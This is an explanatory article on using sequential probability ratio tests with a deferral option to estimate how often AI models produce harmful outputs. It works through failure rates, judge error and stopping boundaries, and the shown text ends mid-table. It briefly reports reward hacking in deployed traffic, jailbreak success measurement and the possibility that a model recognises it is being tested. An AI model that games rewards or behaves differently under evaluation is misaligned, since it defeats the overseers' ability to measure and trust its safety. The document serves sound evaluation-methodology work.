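# Sequential testing with a deferral option for repeated safety evaluation of AI models

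## Repeated safety trials and the three possible actions

Sequential testing is a family of statistical methods for collecting data gradually and deciding after each result or batch whether to continue. In the safety evaluation of AI models, an evaluator usually sends a language model a request and a judge (a person or another model) scores the reply. The evaluator wants to know how often the model does something it should not. A deferral option lets the evaluator stop sampling when the results are inconclusive and pass the case on, for instance to a human reviewer, instead of forcing a verdict. These parts come from separate fields (wartime quality control, clinical trials, and recent work on language models), and no standard procedure yet combines them for safety evaluation.

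### Why one answer is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different text each time, and a small difference in the opening words can determine whether the model refuses or helps. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but its output probably still varies somewhat because of rounding differences in the hardware.

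Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. He gave 876 such requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had a judge model label every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Across all temperatures, 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, drew more than one label. The range was 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0 alone and 5% to 12% at temperature zero.

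Some of this instability comes from Larsen's judge, which sometimes gave different labels to byte-identical answers. The boundary between "refusal" and "partial compliance" also accounts for a good share of the flips. With only two labels, the average over the four models drops from 25% to 18% or 11%, depending on which label the partial answers are given. Instability also varied by topic. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen tested nothing larger than 12 billion parameters, so his percentages are a poor guide to today's largest models. There is stronger evidence that a refusal can turn into compliance on a second try. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the same variability as the reason for running each test item several times. *Refusal-Gated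 Decoding* (2026) measures it as the share of normally refused prompts that draw at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples, which grows with temperature under ordinary sampling.

Some benchmarks put each prompt to the model only once. If the model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, a single answer will look safe 95% of the time, and three answers will all look safe 86% of the time. A single pass gives a rough average over the whole prompt set, but it can't measure the failure rate on any one prompt or distinguish prompts where the model never fails from those where it occasionally does.

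Larsen's advice on sample sizes needs care in safety evaluation because it relies on majority labels. He reports that one answer, drawn across all the temperatures, matches the majority label of twenty answers for 92.5% of prompts, and that three answers raise this to 95%. But a prompt on which the model complies twice in twenty answers has the majority label "refusal", even though those two answers are what a safety evaluator needs to find. The model complied at least once in twenty answers on 454 of his 3,504 prompt-model pairs, or 13%.

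Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 prompts on four models at temperature zero, first with 3 answers per prompt and then with 100. The share of prompts with no observed failure fell for every model. Some of that fall is automatic, because 100 answers give each prompt more chances to fail than 3 do. The failure rates are more informative. Counting only harmful answers, Broadwater estimated rates of 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4% for Gemma 3N E4B, from 9,000 answers each. Over 100,000 queries, that would mean roughly 1,260 harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B and 5,360 from Gemma 3N E4B.

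### Two verdicts and two errors

An evaluator repeatedly asks a model to write a phishing message in the name of a bank, a request it should refuse. Each request is sent in a new conversation with the same settings. Each sampled answer, once scored, is a trial. The trial is a failure if the model writes the message and a non-failure if it declines. The failure rate, *p*, is the probability that such a trial is a failure. The evaluator can't observe *p* directly and has only the count of failures so far.

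To reach a decision the evaluator needs two reference rates. The acceptable rate, *p*₀, is the rate at or below which the model should pass. The unacceptable rate, *p*₁, is higher, and at or above it the model should not pass. There are two verdicts. To clear the model is to treat its rate as acceptable, and to flag it is to treat the rate as unacceptable. Each can be wrong:

- A false clearance is clearing a model whose rate is at least *p*₁. The plan limits its probability to α.
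- A false alarm is flagging a model whose rate is at most *p*₀. The plan limits its probability to β.

The running example from here on uses *p*₀ = 1%, *p*₁ = 5% and α = β = 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and no authority has set them. *p*₀ and *p*₁ are close to Broadwater's two estimates, so a gap of this size is realistic for actual models.

With a 5% limit, if an evaluator tested many models that all failed exactly 5% of the time, at most one in twenty would be cleared. This does not mean that a cleared model has a 95% chance of being acceptable, because that chance also depends on how many of the models tested are bad.

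### The problem of repeated looks

Sampling costs money. Pilditch calculates that a suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item, takes a million calls to a single model. An evaluator will therefore want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear, and the obvious way is to run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first "significant" result.

A significance test calculates how probable results at least this extreme would be if the model's rate were, say, 1%, and the result counts as significant when that probability is 5% or less. This limits the chance of a false positive to 5% only for a single test at a sample size chosen beforehand. Testing repeatedly as data come in and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance, because every additional test is another opportunity for a false positive. An evaluator who stops there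 also never collects the later data that might have corrected the error.

The running example is small enough to work out exactly, assuming the trials are independent (an approximation, as Broadwater says of his own calculations). Suppose the model's true failure rate is 1% and the evaluator tests after each of 100 trials. In the first five trials, a single failure counts as significant, because such a model fails at least once in five trials only 4.9% of the time. A significant result requires two failures from the 6th trial to the 35th, three from the 36th to the 82nd, and four from the 83rd to the 100th. The chance that this acceptable model reaches one of those counts at some point is 11.1%, compared with 1.8% for a single test at trial 100.

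Stopping at the first significant result can also wrongly clear a model, which is the worse error for safety. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% and the evaluator clears the model as soon as its results are significantly better than 5%. This takes 59 trials without a failure, or 93 with one. Within 100 trials, the evaluator wrongly clears the model 7.5% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a single test at the end.

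Medical statisticians met this problem decades ago, since doctors running a trial can hardly be expected not to look at the results. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had analysed their data while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered the question had no rule for stopping. He also tabulated what happens to a nominal 5% test, comparing two equally good treatments, as the looks pile up:

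| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The last row matters to anyone who can easily draw many samples from a model, because an evaluator who tests this way and keeps sampling will eventually get a significant result whatever the truth is.

The remedy is to fix the number of looks before the data come in and make each look stricter, so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. For ten equally spaced looks, Pocock's threshold is about 1% at each. In his worked example, a lymphoma trial of two drug combinations with five looks, the threshold was 1.58% at each look. The final comparison gave a p-value between 1.58% and 5%, which would have been significant if it had been the only look. Because it was the fifth, Pocock judged the result interesting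 but inconclusive. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with putting the warning and the remedy into two simple tables that clinicians could use, and with insisting that the protocol state the number and timing of the looks.

The same problem has begun to appear in work on language models. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier method for deciding when to stop sampling answers to a reasoning problem did not account for repeated peeking at the results, and replaces it with an eighty-year-old test that does.

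### Wald's test and the missing action

During the Second World War, a US Navy officer complained to statisticians at Columbia University that firing trials of a fixed size were wasteful, because an experienced observer could often tell the result after a few hundred rounds. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman could not solve the problem and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which was used for quality control in war production.

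According to Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the most common use of the method was accepting or rejecting a lot of manufactured articles. The inspector picks two values, such as two percentages of defective items, and decides what risk of a wrong decision to accept at each. A safety evaluator does much the same with *p*₀ and *p*₁. The running score, the log-likelihood ratio, rises with each failure and falls with each non-failure. Sampling continues until the score reaches an upper boundary (flag) or a lower one (clear). Wald placed the boundaries so that the chance of ever reaching the wrong one stays at or very near the chosen risk, however many trials that takes, so an evaluator can check the score after every trial.

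Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives a rule with three options at each stage: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. Accepting and rejecting correspond to the two verdicts. The rule has no option to defer, so the test can only keep sampling when a case is unsettled. A factory could tolerate this, but an evaluator with a fixed budget, a release date, or a judge whose scores have started to look doubtful may not be able to.

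So a safety evaluation needs three actions: continue, stop with a verdict, or defer. Deferring ends automatic sampling without clearing or flagging the model, and passes the case to a next step named in the plan. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) builds a similar action into a stopping rule for AI agents that hand a task to a stronger model, and notes that the classical theory does not include deferral as a way to stop. That is true of Wald's formulation, though medicine had something close. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, describes the three conclusions that the statistician Peter Armitage allowed at the end of a trial: treatment A is better, treatment B is better, or a noncommittal statement that the evidence is inadequate. Anscombe added that people would probably take the noncommittal statement to mean that the two treatments were about equal. Similarly, if nobody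 has said what happens after a safety case is deferred, people can easily assume that a model that was not flagged has been cleared.

Without deferral, unsettled cases tend to be given one of the verdicts anyway. Lee and colleagues did this deliberately by setting one of their two error limits extremely high, so that sampling would end on weak evidence whenever no answer was pulling ahead. This is a reasonable way to save computation on maths and science questions, because further samples on such questions seldom help. In a safety test, the equivalent would be clearing models on weak evidence to save money.

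### Three meanings of "the middle"

People who discuss such tests often speak of cases "in the middle", and the phrase can mean any of three things.

Failure rates between *p*₀ and *p*₁ form the indifference zone, where neither verdict counts as an error. In the running example, a model that fails 3% of the time is in this zone, and the evaluator has agreed in advance to accept either verdict.

The test has reached no verdict while the running score is between the two boundaries, a range called the continuation band. Every model starts in this band, even a perfectly safe one.

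Or it can refer to what the evaluator does, that is, to the cases that the evaluator defers.

Four cases from the running example show that a model can be in the middle in one sense but not in another. The evidence column follows Wald's test.

| Case | Rate in the indifference zone? | Evidence in the continuation band? | Deferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate 0.5%; 40 trials, no failures; sampling goes on | No | Yes | No |
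| True rate 3%; 72 trials, no failures; cleared | Yes | No | No |
| True rate 0.5%; 60 trials, no failures; budget spent | No | Yes | Yes |
| True rate 8%; score past the upper boundary, but reviewers dispute what counts as a failure | No | No | Yes |

The second case is less unusual than it may look. A model with a 3% failure rate gets through 72 trials without a failure about 11% of the time, and the test then clears it. Under the plan, this is not an error. The test won't defer on every model with a failure rate between 1% and 5%, because the evaluator observes the score, not the rate.

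Published accounts do confuse these senses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* uses "zone of indifference" for test results that fall between Wald's boundaries, and then says that the procedure must continue forever if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. This is wrong for independent trials, because the score reaches one boundary or the other with probability one, whatever the true rate. Testing does tend to take longest when the true rate is somewhere inside the indifference zone. A wide indifference zone therefore does not give an evaluator a deferral option, and the plan must contain a separate rule for deferral.

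## Choosing the trial, the two failure rates and the permitted errors

Before taking the first sample, an evaluator has to decide what a trial is, who scores it, which two failure rates the test compares, and how often each verdict may be wrong. If the evaluator makes these choices after results start coming in, they can choose definitions that give the verdict they prefer, and the error limits no longer hold.

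### What counts as a trial

In the phishing example, a trial is one answer in a new conversation. Other evaluations need a larger unit. If the evaluator spends ten turns trying to persuade the model to comply, the trial is the whole conversation, and the trial counts as a failure if the model complies at any point. If the model works as an agent, running commands or editing files over many steps, the trial is the whole episode. The steps within an episode depend on one another, so counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is.

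*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the model's last reply, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such calculations in their own favour.

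The choice of unit also determines which rate the test measures. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, the total is between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of answers. The rate per answer could therefore be well below an acceptable rate of 1% or slightly above it.

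A failure rate also depends on the prompts. An evaluator who always sends the same phishing request learns the rate for that wording only. To estimate the rate for phishing requests in general, the evaluator has to draw wordings at random from a representative collection.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) show how much the collection matters. They drew a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared the results with those from "challenging prompts", which OpenAI had selected because they had caused misbehaviour before. In the categories that both collections covered, among behaviours whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change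 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%.

Ordinary traffic also has problems as a source of trials. Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the real one. Their graders scored only the final reply, so a trial in their study is one reply, even when it follows a long conversation.

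Difficult prompts are still the right choice for finding out how a model behaves under attack, but they don't give the failure rate in ordinary use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary users, this comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. The plan should therefore name the population of prompts, since the verdict applies only to that population.

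Some trials end without a score because the answer was cut off, the agent's environment crashed, or the judge returned no usable label. Suppose 100 trials give 1 failure, 95 non-failures and 4 undefined outcomes. The failure rate is 1.0% if the undefined outcomes are dropped and 5% if they are counted as failures, so the same data can match either the acceptable or the unacceptable rate in the running example. Dropping them is reasonable only if their cause has nothing to do with the model's behaviour. If a content filter cuts off harmful answers halfway, for example, dropping those trials removes the failures the evaluator is looking for. Counting undefined outcomes as failures protects against false clearance but causes more false alarms.

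*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems in a closed loop. The protocol labels each hypothesis separately as pass, fail or not estimable, and uses different denominators to report coverage, rejections and false admissions. An evaluator can similarly report the number of trials with undefined outcomes next to the failure rate.

### Who scores the trial

A judge model can mark a safe answer as a failure or miss a real one. Suppose it catches every failure but wrongly marks 2% of safe answers. If the true failure rate is 1%, the apparent rate is

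0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.98%.

An acceptable model now appears to be in the middle of the indifference zone, where the plan offers no protection against flagging it. Even a model that never fails would have an apparent rate of 2%. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

A person can remove this error by reviewing every answer the judge marks. This takes little reading, because the judge marks only about three answers in every hundred, of which one is a real failure. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the judge's labels and adjust the two reference rates. With this judge, a true rate of 1% appears as 2.98% and a true rate of 5% as 6.9%. The unacceptable rate is now only 2.3 times the acceptable one instead of five times, so the test needs more trials. The adjustment also requires the evaluator to know the judge's error rate,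 and it fails if that rate changes during the test.

Missed failures are more dangerous. A judge that misses half of them makes a 5% failure rate look like 2.5%, and reviewing the marked answers won't reveal this because the missed failures are unmarked. The evaluator also needs to have people score a random sample of the unmarked answers, or to plant known failures and count how many the judge catches.

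Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied the judge's randomness in *The Great Pretender*. They tested four ways of generating jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful after a single harmful verdict. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts out of ten, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature zero, the success rate didn't fall.

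It is not entirely clear whether the paper repeated the test by generating new answers to the same jailbreak prompt or by asking the judge again about the same answer, since it describes both. The result at temperature zero fits the second description better, because new answers would sometimes differ even if the judge were consistent. If so, the drop of 12 to 24 points measures how unstable the scoring is and is little evidence of whether a jailbreak works a second time. The paper also gives its sample as 10 prompts in the discussion of results and 1,000 in an appendix. With 10 prompts, a single changed verdict moves the success rate by 10 points. I would trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

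Setting the judge's temperature to zero is still sensible, but it only makes the scores repeatable, not correct. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is a poor rule for clearing models. If the judge labels a harmful answer correctly 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the rule would discard 65% of real failures, because a harmful answer would get all ten harmful verdicts only 35% of the time.

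### The acceptable and unacceptable rates

The expected number of uses is a good starting point for choosing the failure rates. If each use fails with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 5% it is over 99%. To keep the chance of any failure at 5%, the rate has to be about 0.05% for 100 uses and about 0.0005% for 10,000. An acceptable rate of 1% therefore only makes sense when a single failure does limited harm or the request is rare.

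The 63% figure assumes that every use carries the same risk, or at least that each use draws a new prompt at random. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow the failure rate to differ from prompt to prompt. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the average rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times succeeds 1% of the time instead of 63%. Other distributions with the same average give results in between, so an evaluator concerned about repeated attempts needs to know how failures are spread across prompts. From 100 samples, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate of attackers who get 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

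The car industry has more experience with setting such limits. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, derives an acceptable rate from a benchmark. In the worked example, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. For a language model, the benchmark could be the failure rate of the model already in use, if someone has decided that this rate is tolerable.

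Wald's test needs two failure rates, but a benchmark of this kind supplies only one. Betschinske and colleagues examined an earlier proposal for using the test on driver-assistance systems, which took the second rate from a confidence interval around the first. They object that this choice is arbitrary yet has a large effect on how much driving the test requires. The choice of second rate also has a large effect on the number of trials in our running example. With *p*₁ and both error limits fixed at 5%, the table shows how many trials without a failure Wald's test needs before it clears a model, as the other rate varies.

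| Acceptable rate *p*₀ | Failure-free trials needed to clear |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 72 |
| 3% | 142 |
| 4% | 282 |

Every row gives the same protection against clearing a model that fails 5% of the time. When the two failure rates are closer together, each result does less to distinguish between them, so the test runs longer.

Setting *p*₀ at 0.1% would save some trials, but the evaluator would then flag more good models. With that setting, Wald's test flags any model that fails once in the first 20 trials, which happens to a model with a 1% failure rate 18% of the time. *p*₀ determines which models are protected against a false alarm, and this answers part of the objection. An evaluator can set *p*₀ at the failure rate of a model that it would be a real mistake to reject, and write down the reason before testing. This still takes judgement, but other people can examine it.

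Betschinske and colleagues' second objection, which I think matters more for safety, is that the earlier proposal compared the acceptable rate with a worse one, so a system somewhat worse than acceptable could easily pass. They argue that both rates must be at least as strict as the safety limit. Here, *p*₁ should therefore be the limit and *p*₀ should be below it. If no failure rate above 1% is tolerable, *p*₁ should be 1%, and the 5% in the running example is too lax.

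### The permitted errors

A false clearance can put a harmful model into use, while a false alarm causes a delay, a review and perhaps some unnecessary retraining. When the first is much worse, there is little reason to permit both errors at the same rate.

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the losses caused by the two errors. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To minimise the expected loss, the evaluator should clear the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. If the odds are even before testing and *L* is 100, the results have to reduce them by a factor of 100. In the running example, each trial without a failure multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 5% rather than 1% by 0.95/0.99. Reaching the required odds takes 112 such trials in a row, or 73 if *L* is 20.

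This calculation requires the odds, before the test, that a model is bad, and people may disagree widely about those odds. The limit α does not depend on them, because it applies to every bad model, however common bad models are. The cost ratio can therefore guide the choice of α and β but does not determine it.

Reducing α, the limit on false clearance, from 5% to 1% adds only about half as many trials again. With α = 1% and β = 10%, Wald's test needs 110 trials without a failure to clear a model, compared with 72 when both limits are 5%.

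Evaluators may also want to loosen α when testing is expensive. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires no particular confidence level, and its worked example uses 67%, which corresponds to α = 33%. They warn that people could see an unjustified reduction in confidence as negligence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* also uses a loose limit, requiring only that the 95% upper bound on its false-admission rate be at most 20%. It describes this limit as a tolerance for one experiment and not as a general standard, which is a good way to report any such limit.

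### What a clean run can prove

The simplest test clears a model only if it completes *n* trials without a failure. A model with a 5% failure rate passes with probability 0.95ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below 5%, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 trials.

The same calculation works for any rate *p*. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the number of trials is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact number is 299 trials for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, and the upper limit stays above zero however many clean trials there are.

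These numbers assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, a model with a 5% failure rate has a 22% chance of completing 59 trials with no recorded failure. Rare behaviours require more trials. Williams and colleagues set out to test whether any new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out one such behaviour at that rate takes about 100,000 conversations, provided the auditing method recognises it every time.

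The zero-failure test also often fails to clear good models. A model with a 1% failure rate has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. Allowing some failures makes good models more likely to pass, but the test then needs more trials to keep the same limit on false clearance.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate is not cleared |
|---|---|---|
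| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |
| 4 | 181 | 4% |

If the sample size is fixed in advance, the evaluator needs 181 trials to keep both errors within 5%.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a one-sided test. They ask when an evaluator who has seen *k* successes in *n* independent trials of a dangerous task can conclude that the success rate is below a safety threshold. They call this threshold *p*₀, but it corresponds to *p*₁ here. They derive exact tests for a fixed sample, a version of Wald's test, and corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Applying these to published evaluations, they find that several widely cited claims that a capability is absent rest on too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying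 policy claims.

They also report that the sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. In the running example, Wald's test may save trials compared with the 181-trial test, which limits both errors, but not compared with the zero-failure test. Wald's test cannot clear a model before trial 72, while the zero-failure test can do so at trial 59.

"Absent" here means that the success rate is below a threshold when the model is tested in one particular way. Someone with a better prompt or better tools may get a different rate from the same model. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on capability. A success proves that the model can do the task, but failures don't show how much more it could do if tested another way.

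Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind by comparing a failure rate *p* with a rate half as high. If *p* is 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate, and 458 reduce them to a tenth. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is enough for either. If *p* is 0.1%, 520 clean prompts only multiply the odds by 0.77, which is almost no evidence. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when *p* is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

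The mathematics is old and simple, as Kaur says, and the conclusion for very rare harms seems right to me, but the exact boundary is less firm. The maximum of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, although Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Comparing *p* with half of *p* is also a convention, and comparing it with a model that never fails would put the boundary at about 0.0007%. The calculation also assumes nearly independent trials, but many benchmarks reuse the same templates, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be with the same number of independent prompts.

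One of Kaur's main claims is that, for fairly common harms, a benchmark with no failures is stronger evidence than one with a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 for 520 prompts and a rate of 1%. This is easy to misread, because both results favor the lower rate of 0.5% over 1%, and zero failures naturally does so more strongly. A 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts and a 0.5% rate between two and three, so a single failure is fewer than either rate would produce and is also evidence for the lower one.

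Kaur more usefully suggests looking for tests that separate unsafe models from acceptable ones more sharply. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts that unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and acceptable models 0.05% of the time, the same evidence would take about 4,400 answers without a failure. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% for illustration, and a real evaluator would have to measure them. Measuring the first requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Measuring the second is even harder because it requires models already known to be acceptable. If the new model recognises that it is being tested and the reference model did not, a failed campaign lowers the odds by less than a factor of nine.

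## Running a test with two stopping boundaries

Once the plan fixes the trial, the two failure rates and the two error limits, an evaluator can run Wald's test with pencil and paper.

### The score

Suppose the evaluator has seen *k* failures and *m* non-failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the probability of that exact sequence is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᵐ. The likelihood ratio divides this probability at the unacceptable rate by the same probability at the acceptable rate:

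(*p*₁/*p*₀)ᵏ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ᵐ

In the running example, the first bracket is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the second is 0.95/0.99 = 0.9596. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, and each non-failure reduces it by about 4%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The score starts at zero, a failure adds ln 5 = 1.609, and a non-failure subtracts 0.0412. Failures count for more because a model with a 5% failure rate produces them five times as often as a model with a 1% rate, while both produce non-failures at nearly the same rate.

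With both error limits at 5%, Wald's boundaries are +2.944 for flagging and −2.944 for clearing. A model with no failures is cleared at trial 72, because 71 non-failures bring the score only to −2.928. One failure cancels the effect of 39 non-failures, so a model that fails once needs 111 non-failures and is cleared at trial 112. Two failures flag the model only if both come within the first eight trials.

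With *k* failures, the test clears the model at trial 72 + 40*k*. It flags the model if the *k*-th failure comes at or before trial 40*k* − 72, which is trial 8 for the second failure, 48 for the third and 88 for the fourth. These formulas hold for the first 16 failures, after which rounding shifts a limit by one trial. An evaluator can write down the limits before testing and then only has to count trials and failures.

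The table follows a model that fails at trials 30 and 90.

| Trial | Result | Failures so far | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-failure | 0 | −0.041 | Continue |
| 29 | Non-failure | 0 | −1.196 | Continue |
| 30 | Failure | 1 | +0.413 | Continue |
| 72 | Non-failure | 1 | −1.319 | Continue |
| 89 | Non-failure | 1 | −2.020 | Continue |
| 90 | Failure | 2 | −0.411 | Continue |
| 151 | Non-failure | 2 | −2.926 | Continue |
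| 152 | Non-failure | 2 | −2.968 | Clear |

If the model had also failed on trials 41 and 47, the score would have reached 3.014 at trial 47, and the evaluator would have flagged the model then.

When an evaluator sends many requests at once, the order in which the answers are scored can change the verdict. Refusals are usually shorter than phishing messages, so they tend to arrive first. Suppose 100 answers include five failures and all 95 refusals arrive before them. An evaluator who scores answers as they arrive clears the model at trial 72, although the score for all 100 answers is +4.13, well past the boundary for flagging. Scoring the answers in the order of the requests avoids this. Checking the score only at the end of each batch also changes the test. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (Stepanov and Novikov, 2026) points out that a test that can stop only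 between batches has different error probabilities and a different distribution of lengths. An evaluator can still collect answers in batches, as long as the score is updated one answer at a time and the first boundary crossing decides the verdict.

### Where the boundaries come from

Suppose the test flags a model when the likelihood ratio reaches some number *A*. Every run that ends in a flag is then at least *A* times as probable for a 5% model as for a 1% model. Adding up all such runs gives

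P(flag at 5%) ≥ *A* × P(flag at 1%).

Under the plan, the first probability should be 95% and the second 5%. If the ratio landed exactly on *A* each time, the two sides would be equal and *A* would be 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same argument for clearing gives a ratio of 1/19. The natural logarithms of these ratios, 2.944 and −2.944, are the two boundaries. In general, the upper boundary is ln((1 − α)/β) and the lower one is ln(α/(1 − β)), where α is the limit on false clearances and β is the limit on false alarms. Statistics papers and software usually swap these letters, so an evaluator with unequal limits should check which is which.

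Each result moves the score by a fixed step, so the score rarely lands exactly on a boundary and usually passes it by some distance, called the overshoot. In the running example, a pass can carry the score past the lower boundary by at most 0.041, but a failure can carry it past the upper boundary by as much as 1.6. A flag therefore tends to rest on stronger evidence than the plan required, and the false alarm rate is below its limit. Adding up the probabilities of all possible runs gives a false clearance rate of 4.99% at a true failure rate of 5%, and a false alarm rate of 2.9% at a true failure rate of 1%. The two limits also hold for models that fail less than 1% or more than 5% of the time, because the former are even less likely to be flagged and the latter even less likely to be cleared.

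Overshoot is larger when each observation carries more evidence. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, an online lecture with code, simulates Wald's test on two distributions so different that the test needs only 1.59 observations on average. The error limits are 5% and 10%, but the simulated error rates are 1.2% and 2.2%.

Wald thought the approximate boundaries could not appreciably increase either error, and in the running example he is right. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that the boundaries keep the sum of the two errors to at most α + β, but each error can slightly exceed its own limit. With both limits at 5%, either error could be as high as 5.26%. Fischer and Ramdas also note that two software packages for the test, "sprtt" and "SPRT", use these approximate boundaries.

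An evaluator who needs a firm guarantee can flag at a ratio of 1/β and clear at a ratio of α, which Fischer and Ramdas call the conservative version of the test. In the running example, the ratios become 20 and 1/20, and the scores become ±2.996. The test then clears a model with no failures at trial 73 instead of 72, and flags a model with two failures if both come within the first seven trials instead of the first eight. Because it needs so little extra evidence, the conservative version seems the better default for a safety test.

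Fischer and Ramdas also propose a way to recover what overshoot wastes. Suppose the ratio is 10 and the test flags at 20. A failure would multiply the ratio by 5, but doubling it is enough to reach 20. In the one-sided form of their method, a failure at this point only doubles the ratio, and in exchange a non-failure lowers it by 1.0% instead of 4.0%. The false alarm limit still holds, and the test never flags later than the original. In their simulations, the two-sided form needed fewer samples than Wald's approximate test while keeping both error rates within their limits.

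### How long the test takes

The average length follows from Wald's equation, in which the average final score equals the average step times the average number of trials. For a 1% model, the average step is 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.0412 = −0.0247. If overshoot is ignored, the final score is −2.944 in 95% of runs and +2.944 in the other 5%, an average of −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.0247 gives 107 trials. For a 5% model, the average step is +0.0413, and the same calculation gives 64 trials. At a true rate of about 2.5%, the average step is zero, so the division is impossible, but a version of the equation that uses squared steps gives 131 trials.

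All three numbers are too low because the score ends past the boundary, not exactly on it. The table gives exact results for boundaries at ±2.944.

| True failure rate | Chance of clearing | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 89 |
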